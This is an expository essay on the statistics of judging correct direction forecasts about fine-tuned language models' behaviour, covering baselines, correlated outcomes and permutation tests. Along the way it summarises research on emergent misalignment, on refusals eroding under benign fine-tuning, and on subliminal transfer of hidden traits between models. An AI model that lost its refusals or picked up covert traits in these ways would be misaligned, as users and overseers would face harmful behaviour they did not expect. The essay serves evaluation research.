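# Correlated Interventions and Effective Sample Size in Counts of Correct Direction Forecasts

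## What does a count of correct direction calls show when the calls are independent?

A direction call is a prediction, made before anyone knows the result, that a deliberate change to a language model will raise or lower some behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or the refusal of harmful requests. A call that turns out right is a hit. Researchers usually report how many of their calls were hits, and readers tend to take a long run of hits as a sign that the forecaster knows something about how training works. If a forecaster predicts that each of twelve fine-tunes will raise a certain behaviour, and all twelve do, how strongly that record suggests such knowledge depends on how easily someone who knew nothing about training could have matched it.

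Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, a little further on a chosen dataset. ("Base model" often refers more narrowly to a model that has learned only to predict the next word of text, but here it can also be a finished chat assistant.) The effect on behaviour can be hard to predict from the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using two datasets, neither of which teaches that robbery is acceptable. The chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses when a user asks how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, it begins to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, it still refuses.

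Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Forecasting* that predicting such changes would let a developer fix the dataset before training a worse model. *Where do LLM values come from*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more ambitious case. It treats prediction from training data as a proxy for understanding, because people who predict well presumably know why models pick up the behaviours they do. The evidence for this inference is a count of correct predictions.

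### How a noisy score becomes "up" or "down"

Marking a call right or wrong requires a numerical measure of the behaviour. Cao and colleagues put 288 harmful requests to each model, had a second language model judge the answers, and used the share of requests the model complied with as its behaviour score. The direction is the sign of the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's.

The difference between two models' scores can be positive or negative by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a draw from a much larger pool, so a score s on n yes-or-no questions has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 20% on 288 requests, this is 2.4 percentage points. Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. By Miller's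 formula, if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. This comparison does not reduce the noise that comes from training itself. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-14B three times on the same programming dataset, with a different random seed each time. Harmful compliance rose from 1.4% to 10.1% in one run, 13.2% in another and 35.8% in the third.

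Researchers therefore add a rule for how large a change must be before it counts. Cao and colleagues require a rise of at least 10 points. Chen and colleagues require a rise that is statistically significant and exceeds the drift the same model shows after fine-tuning on harmless factual questions and answers. They added the second condition because they ask each model 200 multiple-choice questions twenty times each, and with that many answers, a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which number a model picks when any would do, labels very small effects "unresolved" and gives them no direction.

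These choices change the tally. Most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Of the 120 LoRA runs, 74 raised harmful compliance by at least 5 points, 66 by at least 10 and 53 by at least 15. If every run below the threshold counts as a miss, a forecaster who always said "up" would be right on most of the runs under the first two thresholds and on fewer than half under the third. The rule has to be set before the results come in, or the forecaster can pick the one that gives the best score.

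### Twelve coin flips

The usual way to judge a count of hits is to work out how often guessing would match it. Assume that the forecaster has no insight at all, so that each call is right with probability 1/2, and that the calls are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the chances of the others. Statisticians call an assumption of this kind, which they set up in order to see how badly the data fit it, a null hypothesis. Under it the twelve calls behave like twelve flips of a fair coin, and the number of hits follows the binomial distribution:

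P(k hits out of n) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the chance that a single call is right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n calls are right. With p = 1/2, all 4096 sequences of twelve results are equally likely, and only one has every call right, so the probability of twelve out of twelve is 1/4096, or about 0.00024. Getting ten or more right is much more likely. There are 66 ways to get exactly ten, 12 ways to get eleven and one way to get twelve, so the probability is 79/4096, or about 0.019.

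In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to edits inside language models. They expect, based on psychology, that people blame an agent more for a deliberate act. They strengthen or weaken a model's internal representation of intention, count the questions on which its verdict moves the expected way, and compute the chance of at least that many successes in N flips of a fair coin. A verdict that does not move counts as a failure, which lowers the score expected from guessing. If a fifth of verdicts do not move, random guesses of direction will be right 40% of the time on average, not 50%.

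Both 0.00024 and 0.019 are p-values. The American Statistical Association (ASA) defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed (quoted in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*), so the figure for ten hits includes eleven and twelve. A p-value is not the probability that the forecaster was guessing, a misreading the ASA warns against in the principles listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Statistics organization speaks out on p values*. If 4,096 people each flipped a coin for their twelve calls, on average one of them would get every call right, and that person would have a p-value of 0.00024 without any insight. A small p-value indicates that the data fit the model poorly, which could be because any of the model's assumptions is wrong, whether that is the absence of insight,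 the 1/2 chance of being right on each call, or the independence of the calls.

### When "up" is the usual answer

A success probability of 1/2 per call is too low a baseline when one direction is more common than the other. Suppose that 70% of fine-tunes raise the behaviour. Someone who says "up" every time, without looking at any data, is right on each call with probability 0.7 and gets all twelve right with probability 0.7^12, or about 0.014. This is still small, but it is 57 times the probability with coin flips. The probability of ten or more correct calls rises from 0.019 to 0.25, so a record that looked like fair evidence becomes an ordinary one. The score from always giving the more common direction is called the constant-direction baseline.

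Seventy per cent is plausible. Cao and colleagues found that 84 of their 138 fine-tunes (61%) cleared the ten-point threshold. These included 81 of the 90 fine-tunes on the three general instruction datasets, but only 3 of the 48 on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. All 90 instruction fine-tunes rose by some amount, so a forecaster who says "up" for any twelve of them will be right every time.

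The way researchers select their interventions can raise the rate further. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for expressing particular values and measured how often it agreed with users inappropriately. They chose twenty values for their strong measured link with sycophancy, and 19 of the 20 resulting conditions produced more inappropriate agreement than the neutral baseline. Anyone who knew how these values were chosen could have predicted the direction of nearly all the effects. When the researchers drew twenty values at random, the effects went both ways. Emphasising "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while emphasising "clinical precision" produced less than suppressing it.

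The common answer can also be that nothing much happens. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, only 95 of 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode showed a rise that met both of their conditions, so a forecaster who always says "no rise" scores about 78%. At these rates, and still with independent calls, somebody who makes the same call every time would do as follows:

| Constant call | Chance that one call is right | 12 hits out of 12 | 10 or more out of 12 |
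|---|---|---|---|
| Either direction, fair coin | 50% | 0.00024 | 0.019 |
| "Up", all 138 benign fine-tunes, 10-point bar | 60.9% | 0.0026 | 0.093 |
| "Up", hypothetical | 70% | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| "No rise", 426 test combinations | 77.7% | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| "Up", 90 instruction fine-tunes, 10-point bar | 90% | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| "Up", 20 selected values | 95% | 0.54 | 0.98 |

A study's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the more common sign alone would be correct, and some studies do report this. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examines steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations while it runs. Among the side effects forecast to be largest, the forecasts had the correct sign 68–78% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common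 sign.

A control can also provide a baseline for a count of correct calls. *When Every Choice Is Correct* tested predictions of which way an edit at a chosen site in the model Qwen3-4B would shift its preference between the numbers 17 and 23. A control edit of matched size shifted the preference in the predicted direction on 20 of 36 trials and in the opposite direction on 2, with 14 unresolved. Excluding the unresolved trials, the control matched the prediction on 20 of 22. Edits at the chosen site produced larger effects, so the prediction was informative, but a count of correct directions alone would have been poor evidence of that.

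In *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023) separate the accuracy of economic forecasts from skill, which is accuracy beyond what a rule such as "always up" would reach. A forecast that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow is perfectly accurate but takes hardly any skill. Their method sorts calls and outcomes into a two-by-two table of ups and downs. For the record of twelve, all the entries fall in one cell, so the Peirce score, a standard measure of skill, is undefined (zero divided by zero). Fisher's exact test, which compares the match between calls and outcomes with the matches from every way of shuffling the same calls, gives a p-value of 1 because shuffling twelve identical calls changes nothing.

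Correct calls show more when they go in both directions. If six of the twelve calls had been "up" and six "down", and all had been right, only one of the 924 ways to order them would have matched the outcomes (a p-value of about 0.0011), and "always up" would have scored six. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) made a two-sided prediction of this kind. It measured, for each prompt, whether a reward model (a model that scores answers) favoured answers that agreed with the user's bias. It correctly predicted that picking the highest-scoring of several answers would raise sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and lower it on the others.

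### What the calculation assumes

Two calls are correlated when learning that one was right changes the odds that the other was right. Suppose two calls are each right half the time. If they are independent, both are right a quarter of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, both are right half the time, and the correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, both are right three eighths of the time, midway between those two cases. Correlation measures whether calls tend to be right or wrong together, and it can be high for both good forecasters and guessers.

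The figure of 1/4096 assumes that 1/2 is the right chance level and that the twelve calls are independent. The first assumption is fairly easy to repair by replacing the coin with a constant-direction baseline or a control. The second matters from here on, because fine-tunes that share a base model or training data may well move together, and twelve calls on them can then amount to far fewer than twelve tests. Miller makes the equivalent point that a group of perfectly correlated scores on test questions acts as a single observation. If all twelve calls succeed or fail together, a forecaster with no insight gets all twelve right with probability 1/2.

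## Why do related fine-tunes often change behaviour in the same direction?

Two results can move together because they have a shared cause, which is any single factor that affects several outcomes at once. The fine-tunes may start from the same base model or learn from similar data. The behaviours may be aspects of one trait, so that a change in the trait changes all of them. The scores may also depend on the same judge model, test questions or training settings. Most records contain more than one shared cause. For example, a researcher might fine-tune one Llama model on twelve datasets with the same script and grade the results with the same judge. Nearly everything except the data is then the same across the fine-tunes, and the datasets may be similar too.

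### Many behaviours, one trait

If a model becomes less willing to refuse, its score will fall on every behaviour that involves refusing. *Where do LLM values come from*, the post that proposed prediction as a proxy for understanding, encountered this problem on a large scale. It examines how post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a chat assistant, changes a model's "values", which are general considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health, that influence how the model answers subjective questions. It mainly studies Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose data and intermediate versions are public for every stage of training. It also compares other models before and after fine-tuning, including versions of Llama-8B and Gemma-9B.

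Their test has 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model compares each answer with sample answers that range from strongly opposing each value to strongly favouring it. The researchers treat each query as a match between two values and use a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into ratings. Olmo's ratings changed most at two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations raised the ratings of safety-related values. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered them again. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes separate experiments in which the company Goodfire similarly found that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests.

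The researchers then tried to predict the changes from the data alone. For each pair in a DPO dataset, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared the dataset's answer with the model's own answer. They projected the average difference onto a direction representing each value, and predicted that the values with the largest projections would rise most. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper on the same work by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes for Olmo's DPO stage.

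Many of the 265 values turned out to measure the same thing, so a correlation of that size across them is weaker evidence than it looks. For some values, the sample answer that favoured the value most was usually a refusal. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining a request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample answers that were refusals. Among twelve leading models, Claude models tended to rank the high-refusal values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Most of Olmo's value change during DPO came from becoming less likely to refuse, and Sun and colleagues warn that their method is probably just detecting this simpler change.

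In the post, the researchers tried to remove the confounder by rewriting the test with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and sample answers that contained no refusals. Value changes still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly, and the researchers attribute the remaining correlation to a broader "safety" factor. The method sometimes outperformed a ranking by refusal score alone, so it seems to detect something beyond refusal in those cases. It also predicted whether refusal would rise or fall, which a refusal score cannot do. The researchers still call their overall results somewhat inconclusive.

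Other traits also change together. Arora, Schluter and colleagues report in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that training a model to express one value can change its behaviour on others, and that some values make it more sycophantic. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped how models represent personality traits, including sycophancy and "evil", in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, and found that the arrangement hardly changed when fine-tuning corrupted a model. If the arrangement persists, traits that were close together before training are likely to remain so afterwards.

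How much a single trait explains depends on which behaviours are measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each and scored all 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The usual measure of emergent misalignment, the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions, correlated at 0.84 with the average change across the eight behaviours but left about 40% of the variance in the behaviour profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise. The eight behaviours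 therefore count here as more than one independent measurement but fewer than eight.

### The same base model

A little calculus shows why the base model matters. For a small change Δ to the parameters θ₀ of a base model, a behaviour score s changes by approximately

s(θ₀ + Δ) − s(θ₀) ≈ g · Δ

where g records how sensitive the score is to each parameter. Every fine-tune of that model has the same g. Two datasets produce different updates, but if both updates lie on the same side of g, the score moves in the same direction. On a different base model g is different, and the same two datasets might move the score the other way.

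Training on a few examples could in principle leave other behaviour alone, if g · Δ happened to be zero for it. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions this is impossible. They measure spillover as the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs, and show that, up to a constant and with the outputs on their normal scale,

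spillover ≥ (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here ‖r₀‖ is the initial gap between the model's outputs and the training targets, and σ is how strongly the outputs on the training examples can respond to a change in the parameters. The overlap γ measures how much a parameter change that affects outputs on the training examples must also affect outputs on other inputs. If γ is well above zero, fitting the examples also changes behaviour on other inputs, even when the parameters hardly move. The proof covers training on few examples with squared error, and the experiments use linear and simple non-linear models, so the result is only a plausible account of what happens in a language model. It also gives the size of the spillover but not its direction.

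In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) argue that because a model trains much less on safety than on ordinary text, safety training only shallowly changes its earlier behaviour. They argue that later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to push the model part of the way back. To test this, they defined a "reversion direction" from the model's training history and compared it with the drift in the model's activations during fine-tuning. On the cosine similarity scale, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions, the two scored 0.43 after one training update and 0.65 after twenty.

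All 24 measurements of this kind exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed because activations do not vary equally in all directions, and the measurements are not independent because the same runs were measured at more than one step. Poppi and Lukas got better evidence from an intervention. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, the rate of harmful answers after 100 steps was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and the model learned its task almost as well. They do not claim to have found the only safety direction. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) found in five Llama and Qwen models that the directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour. The two results are compatible if fine-tunes lose safety along a shared direction that also affects other abilities.

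The best-studied group of related fine-tunes uses three datasets of harmful advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Turner and colleagues created them in 2025 for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, partly because models trained on insecure code often answered incoherently. A Qwen coding model gave incoherent answers 33% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with less than 1% for fine-tunes on the advice datasets. Although the topics have little in common, *Where do LLM values come from* found that all three datasets pushed Llama-8B in essentially the same direction along the two main axes of its value representations. The resulting models also ranked their values similarly.

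Studies of the models' internals also find similarities between related fine-tunes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several models trained on different datasets, and that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the three advice datasets and looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that contributed most to misalignment. They ranked 368 heads in each model, and three heads were in the top five for every model. If each top five had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all of them would have been below one in a thousand.

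Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each, but it suggests that the three models produce misaligned answers partly through the same mechanisms, inherited from their shared base model.

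Some of a fine-tune's behaviour can be predicted from the base model before training begins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on a test prompt, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that lay closer to the training data in the base model's activation space. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

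### Subliminal learning

The clearest sign that a shared base model matters is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and the student sometimes comes to favour cats too.

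Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, which relies on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. The argument is short for a teacher that has itself been through a little fine-tuning. Suppose that the base model has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that produced the love of cats. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to copy the teacher's outputs. On an input x, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to the parameters. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a positive step size. The part of this movement that points along δ is proportional to

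δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which cannot be negative. Whatever the inputs are, the student moves towards the teacher or stays level with it, and so tends to pick up the teacher's other traits. If the student starts from different parameters, its sensitivities are different, δ no longer describes the gap between the two models, and the guarantee disappears.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained teachers to favour an animal, removed any trace of it from the teachers' number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control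 student.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
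| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these groups beat the controls far more often than expected by chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though having one makes it much stronger. The title of the LoRA paper attributes the effect to the training method, but Tang and colleagues also produced it in Pythia by updating all the weights with plain gradient descent.

Because of subliminal learning, someone counting direction forecasts may not be able to spot a shared cause by reading the training data. A dataset of numbers and a dataset of computer code could look unrelated but still shift a base model's behaviour in the same direction because the same teacher model generated both.

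### Similar training data

The three advice datasets differ in topic but have the same format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a harmful reply. Li and colleagues tested how much of the similarity between the resulting models comes from the shared format. They rewrote the medical dataset and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks with the same content, and rewrote the insecure code as requests for advice. Changing the format in either direction reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

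The format also affected how similar the misalignment directions were. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had one of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences had a similarity of 0.80, although the advice is dangerous and the preferences are merely odd. The similarity between medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code was only 0.46. Soligo and colleagues' finding that different datasets converge on one direction therefore seems to hold for datasets in a similar conversational format, but not across formats. Twelve advice datasets on different topics may provide little more independent evidence than one, while adding a code dataset could provide more.

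Length is another surface feature that datasets can share. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained models alternately on misaligned and aligned data. The models seemed to recover their good behaviour rapidly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length. Even the frequency of particular numbers can be enough to transmit a preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference with Pythia models and 5–36% with OLMo models.

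Two datasets can have the same effect without sharing any examples. In *Where do LLM values come from*, predictions based on 1% of a dataset were about the same as those based on all of it, which suggests that the relevant signal is spread throughout the data. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the training examples that seemed to teach Olmo certain habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. When they retrained the model, most of the habits hardly changed. Goodfire had more success with compliance and traced part of it to specific preference pairs. Checking two datasets for duplicate examples is therefore a poor test of whether they are independent. They probably have similar averages if they were sampled from one large collection or generated by the same model.

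### The same judge, questions and recipe

Results can also move together because researchers usually measure the base model once and compare every fine-tune with that score. If the score is too low by chance, every measured change is shifted upward by the same amount. Suppose that each model's score has an independent error of variance v. The error in each difference then has variance 2v, and the errors in any two differences have covariance v because both include the base model's error. Their correlation is v/2v, or 0.5, even if the fine-tunes have nothing else in common. This matters most when the true changes are small enough for the error to reverse their apparent sign.

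A judge model can introduce a similar error. Li and colleagues compared their judge's harmfulness scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60. If the disagreements are random, they will partly cancel out over many answers. But if the judge tends to wrongly rate blunt answers as malicious, for example, every dataset that makes a model blunter will appear to make it more harmful.

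The choice of questions can cause a test to miss changes from several fine-tunes at once. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the average misalignment rate on the usual eight questions was 0.00 both for insecure code and for a dataset of flawed mathematics. The longer test showed a rise in discrimination after fine-tuning on the insecure code and a rise in deception after fine-tuning on the flawed mathematics. Forecasts of an increase for both datasets would therefore have been wrong on the eight questions, though both could have been right on the longer test.

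In that study, the thirteen datasets had large effects on most of the models but almost none on Qwen3.8-27B, whose misalignment rate went from 0.135 to 0.137. The researchers suggest that their LoRA set-up could not change enough of the model, because in 48 of its 64 layers it left the component that combines information across the text untouched. If they are right, this one detail of the training recipe explains all thirteen null results.

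These causes are hard to separate. Haseeb and Tahir's three models share a base model, a LoRA configuration, a learning rate, a judge and a set of prompts. The paired answers they used to find the misalignment directions all came from the medical model, which could make the other two models look more similar to it than they are. Their experiment is good evidence that the three fine-tunes are related, but it cannot show how much of the relationship comes from the base model and how much from the rest of the design.

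### When related fine-tunes diverge

Fine-tunes of the same base model do not always share a direction. Li and colleagues studied an Olmo model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the same base model after training on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The two kinds of training had therefore changed the base model in different ways.

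Data that looks safe can also make a model less safe. In *Where do LLM values come from*, DPO training on a dataset intended to make models harmless made Olmo less safe. The prediction method had indicated the opposite, because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Olmo probably became less safe because even the preferred answers were much less safe than its own would have been. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, a Harvard student project with preliminary results, reports that training a model on its own regenerated answers improved its alignment, while training on other models' answers did harm.

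In the same post, the researchers trained Olmo twice, once on 16,000 preference pairs and once on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Training on the swapped pairs clearly raised the values associated with refusal, while training on the original pairs had a weaker, less predictable effect. The researchers conclude that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo its existing safety training, which fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning naturally pulls a model back towards its older behaviour. Both findings could be right, because DPO on chosen pairs is a different intervention from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. But a forecaster who relied on reversion as a general rule would have expected the safety training to be easier to undo than to strengthen.

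The effect of the same datasets can also depend heavily on the model. Averaged over the thirteen datasets in Domingues and colleagues' study, the rise in sycophancy was 44% of the largest possible rise for Ministral-3-14B and 0.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Deception changed more consistently, rising on average in all eight models, though negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B.

Chance in training weakens the connection further. Harmful compliance rose in all three of Cao and colleagues' repeated runs of Qwen3-14B, but one rise fell short of their ten-point rule. Seeds therefore matter most for changes close to a threshold, and a strong shared cause can still push every run past it. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations only once, and their error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the choice of seed. If two of their datasets appear to affect the same model differently, a second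 run of each might narrow or reverse the difference.

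## When do correlated outcomes produce correlated hits?

Related fine-tunes often move in the same direction, but how much this correlates a forecaster's hits depends on how the forecaster chose the calls. Suppose two fine-tunes always move together. A forecaster who says "up" for both will be right twice or wrong twice, while one who says "up" for the first and "down" for the second will be right exactly once. If the forecaster flips a separate coin for each call, the two hits are independent.

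### The product rule

We write each call C as +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", and each outcome Y in the same way. The product CY is then +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss. We assume for now that "up" and "down" are equally likely, both as calls and as outcomes, and that the calls carry no information about the outcomes. This is the earlier hypothesis of a forecaster without insight, except that the twelve calls may now depend on one another, and so may the twelve outcomes.

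Under these assumptions C, Y and CY all have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between any two calls, outcomes or hits is the average of their product. For the hits on fine-tunes 1 and 2, with E standing for the average,

corr(hit₁, hit₂) = E[C₁Y₁ · C₂Y₂] = E[C₁C₂] · E[Y₁Y₂] = ρ_C · ρ_Y

The middle step regroups the four factors and splits the average of their product into a product of two averages, which is valid because the calls are independent of the outcomes. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.8 and the calls have a correlation of 0.5, the hits have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

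A similar product appears in regression. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, consider data in clusters, or groups of observations that may be correlated. The extra variance from clustering depends on the within-cluster correlation of the explanatory variable times that of the errors, so it disappears if either is zero. They cite a study by Moulton of the earnings of 18,946 workers in 49 US states. The errors of workers in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but the explanatory variable had the same value for everyone in a state, and the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the usual ones. A forecaster who makes the same call for every fine-tune of a base model has much the same problem, because the call, like Moulton's explanatory variable, does not vary within the group.

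When one direction is more common than the other, the formula needs two more terms. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, derived a general expression for the covariance of two products. If the calls are independent of the outcomes, it reduces to

cov(C₁Y₁, C₂Y₂) = cov(C₁, C₂) · cov(Y₁, Y₂) + c² · cov(Y₁, Y₂) + y² · cov(C₁, C₂)

Here c is the mean call and y is the mean outcome, each assumed for simplicity to be the same for both fine-tunes. If "up" has probability q, the mean is 2q − 1, so a 70% chance of "up" gives 0.4. Dividing the covariance by the variance of CY, 1 − c²y², gives the correlation.

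For someone who always says "up", c is 1 and the calls do not vary, so only the second term remains. The correlation between hits is then cov(Y₁, Y₂)/(1 − y²), which is the correlation between the outcomes. Twelve "up" calls therefore inherit all of it. Some other ways of making calls without insight pass on less. These are the results when the outcomes are evenly split and have a correlation of 0.8:

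| How the forecaster chooses the twelve calls | Correlation between two hits |
|---|---|
| "Up" every time | 0.80 |
| One coin flip, used for all twelve | 0.80 |
| Separate flips of a coin that lands "up" 80% of the time | 0.29 |
| Separate flips of a fair coin | 0 |
| Six "up" and six "down", in random order | −0.07 |

If each forecast is a separate fair coin flip, the hits are fully independent, not just uncorrelated, because each flip has an even chance of matching its outcome, whatever the outcomes are. The probability of twelve hits is then exactly 1/4096, even if the twelve fine-tunes are copies of a single model. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reaches a parallel conclusion about experiments. In its framework, correlation between the outcomes does not settle whether to adjust for clusters, which depends on how researchers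 sample the units and assign the treatments.

The third term of the formula can make hits correlated even when the outcomes are independent. If each fine-tune independently has a 70% chance of going up, and the forecaster flips one coin and uses it for all twelve calls, the correlation between hits is 0.16, because the coin determines whether each call has a 70% or a 30% chance of being right.

Real forecasters rely on beliefs rather than coin flips, and one belief can determine many calls. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 predicted how much further the loss, a measure of a model's error, would fall before a training run ended. When the prompt stated the number of passes over the data, its final forecast was too low on 43 of 47 fine-tuning runs that made several passes. Of its 47 explanations, 43 mentioned memorisation or overfitting, compared with 2 when it saw only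 the loss curve. The researchers did not test whether removing the number of passes from the prompt would remove the error, but a single expectation seems to lie behind most of these forecasts. Had that expectation been correct, it would have produced a long run of hits.

The product rule describes forecasters without insight, and it can fail for anyone else. In an earlier version of their paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated about 100,000 observations in 100 clusters. Within clusters, the explanatory variable and the errors each had a correlation of 0.001, but their product had a correlation of 0.5, because the treatment raised the outcome in half the clusters and lowered it in the other half. A forecaster whose theory is right about Llama models and backwards for Qwen models could produce the same pattern. Within each family, the calls could be evenly mixed and uncorrelated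 with one another, and so could the outcomes, yet every Llama call would be a hit and every Qwen call a miss. The rule is therefore suitable for testing whether a forecaster has any insight, but not for putting error bars on the accuracy of one who has some.

### Shuffling the calls

The rule suggests a test that does not require an estimate of how correlated the outcomes are. The test keeps the outcomes fixed, rearranges the forecaster's calls within each cluster in every possible way, and counts the hits for each arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements with at least as many hits as the actual one. Every arrangement is scored against the same outcomes, so whatever made them move together cannot make the actual hit count look unusually high.

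Twelve "up" calls can be arranged in only one way, which is why they got a p-value of 1 earlier, while six "up" and six "down" calls can be arranged in 924 ways. If six fine-tunes went up and six went down, one of those arrangements has twelve hits, 36 have ten and 225 have eight. An odd number of hits is impossible because each wrong "up" comes with a wrong "down". A forecaster with ten hits therefore has a p-value of 37/924, or 0.04, about twice what the coin-flip calculation gives.

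The result also depends on how the calls are spread over clusters. All the forecasters in this table have twelve hits out of twelve:

| Calls, all correct | Arrangements within clusters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster, twelve "up" | 1 | 1 |
| One cluster, eleven "up" and one "down" | 12 | 0.083 |
| One cluster, six "up" and six "down" | 924 | 0.0011 |
| Three clusters, each with two "up" and two "down" | 216 | 0.0046 |
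| Six clusters, each with one "up" and one "down" | 64 | 0.016 |
| Two clusters, one with six "up" and one with six "down" | 1 | 1 |

The forecaster in the last row made calls in both directions but always gave the same call to fine-tunes in the same cluster. Shuffling all twelve calls together would give 1/924, which does not account for this.

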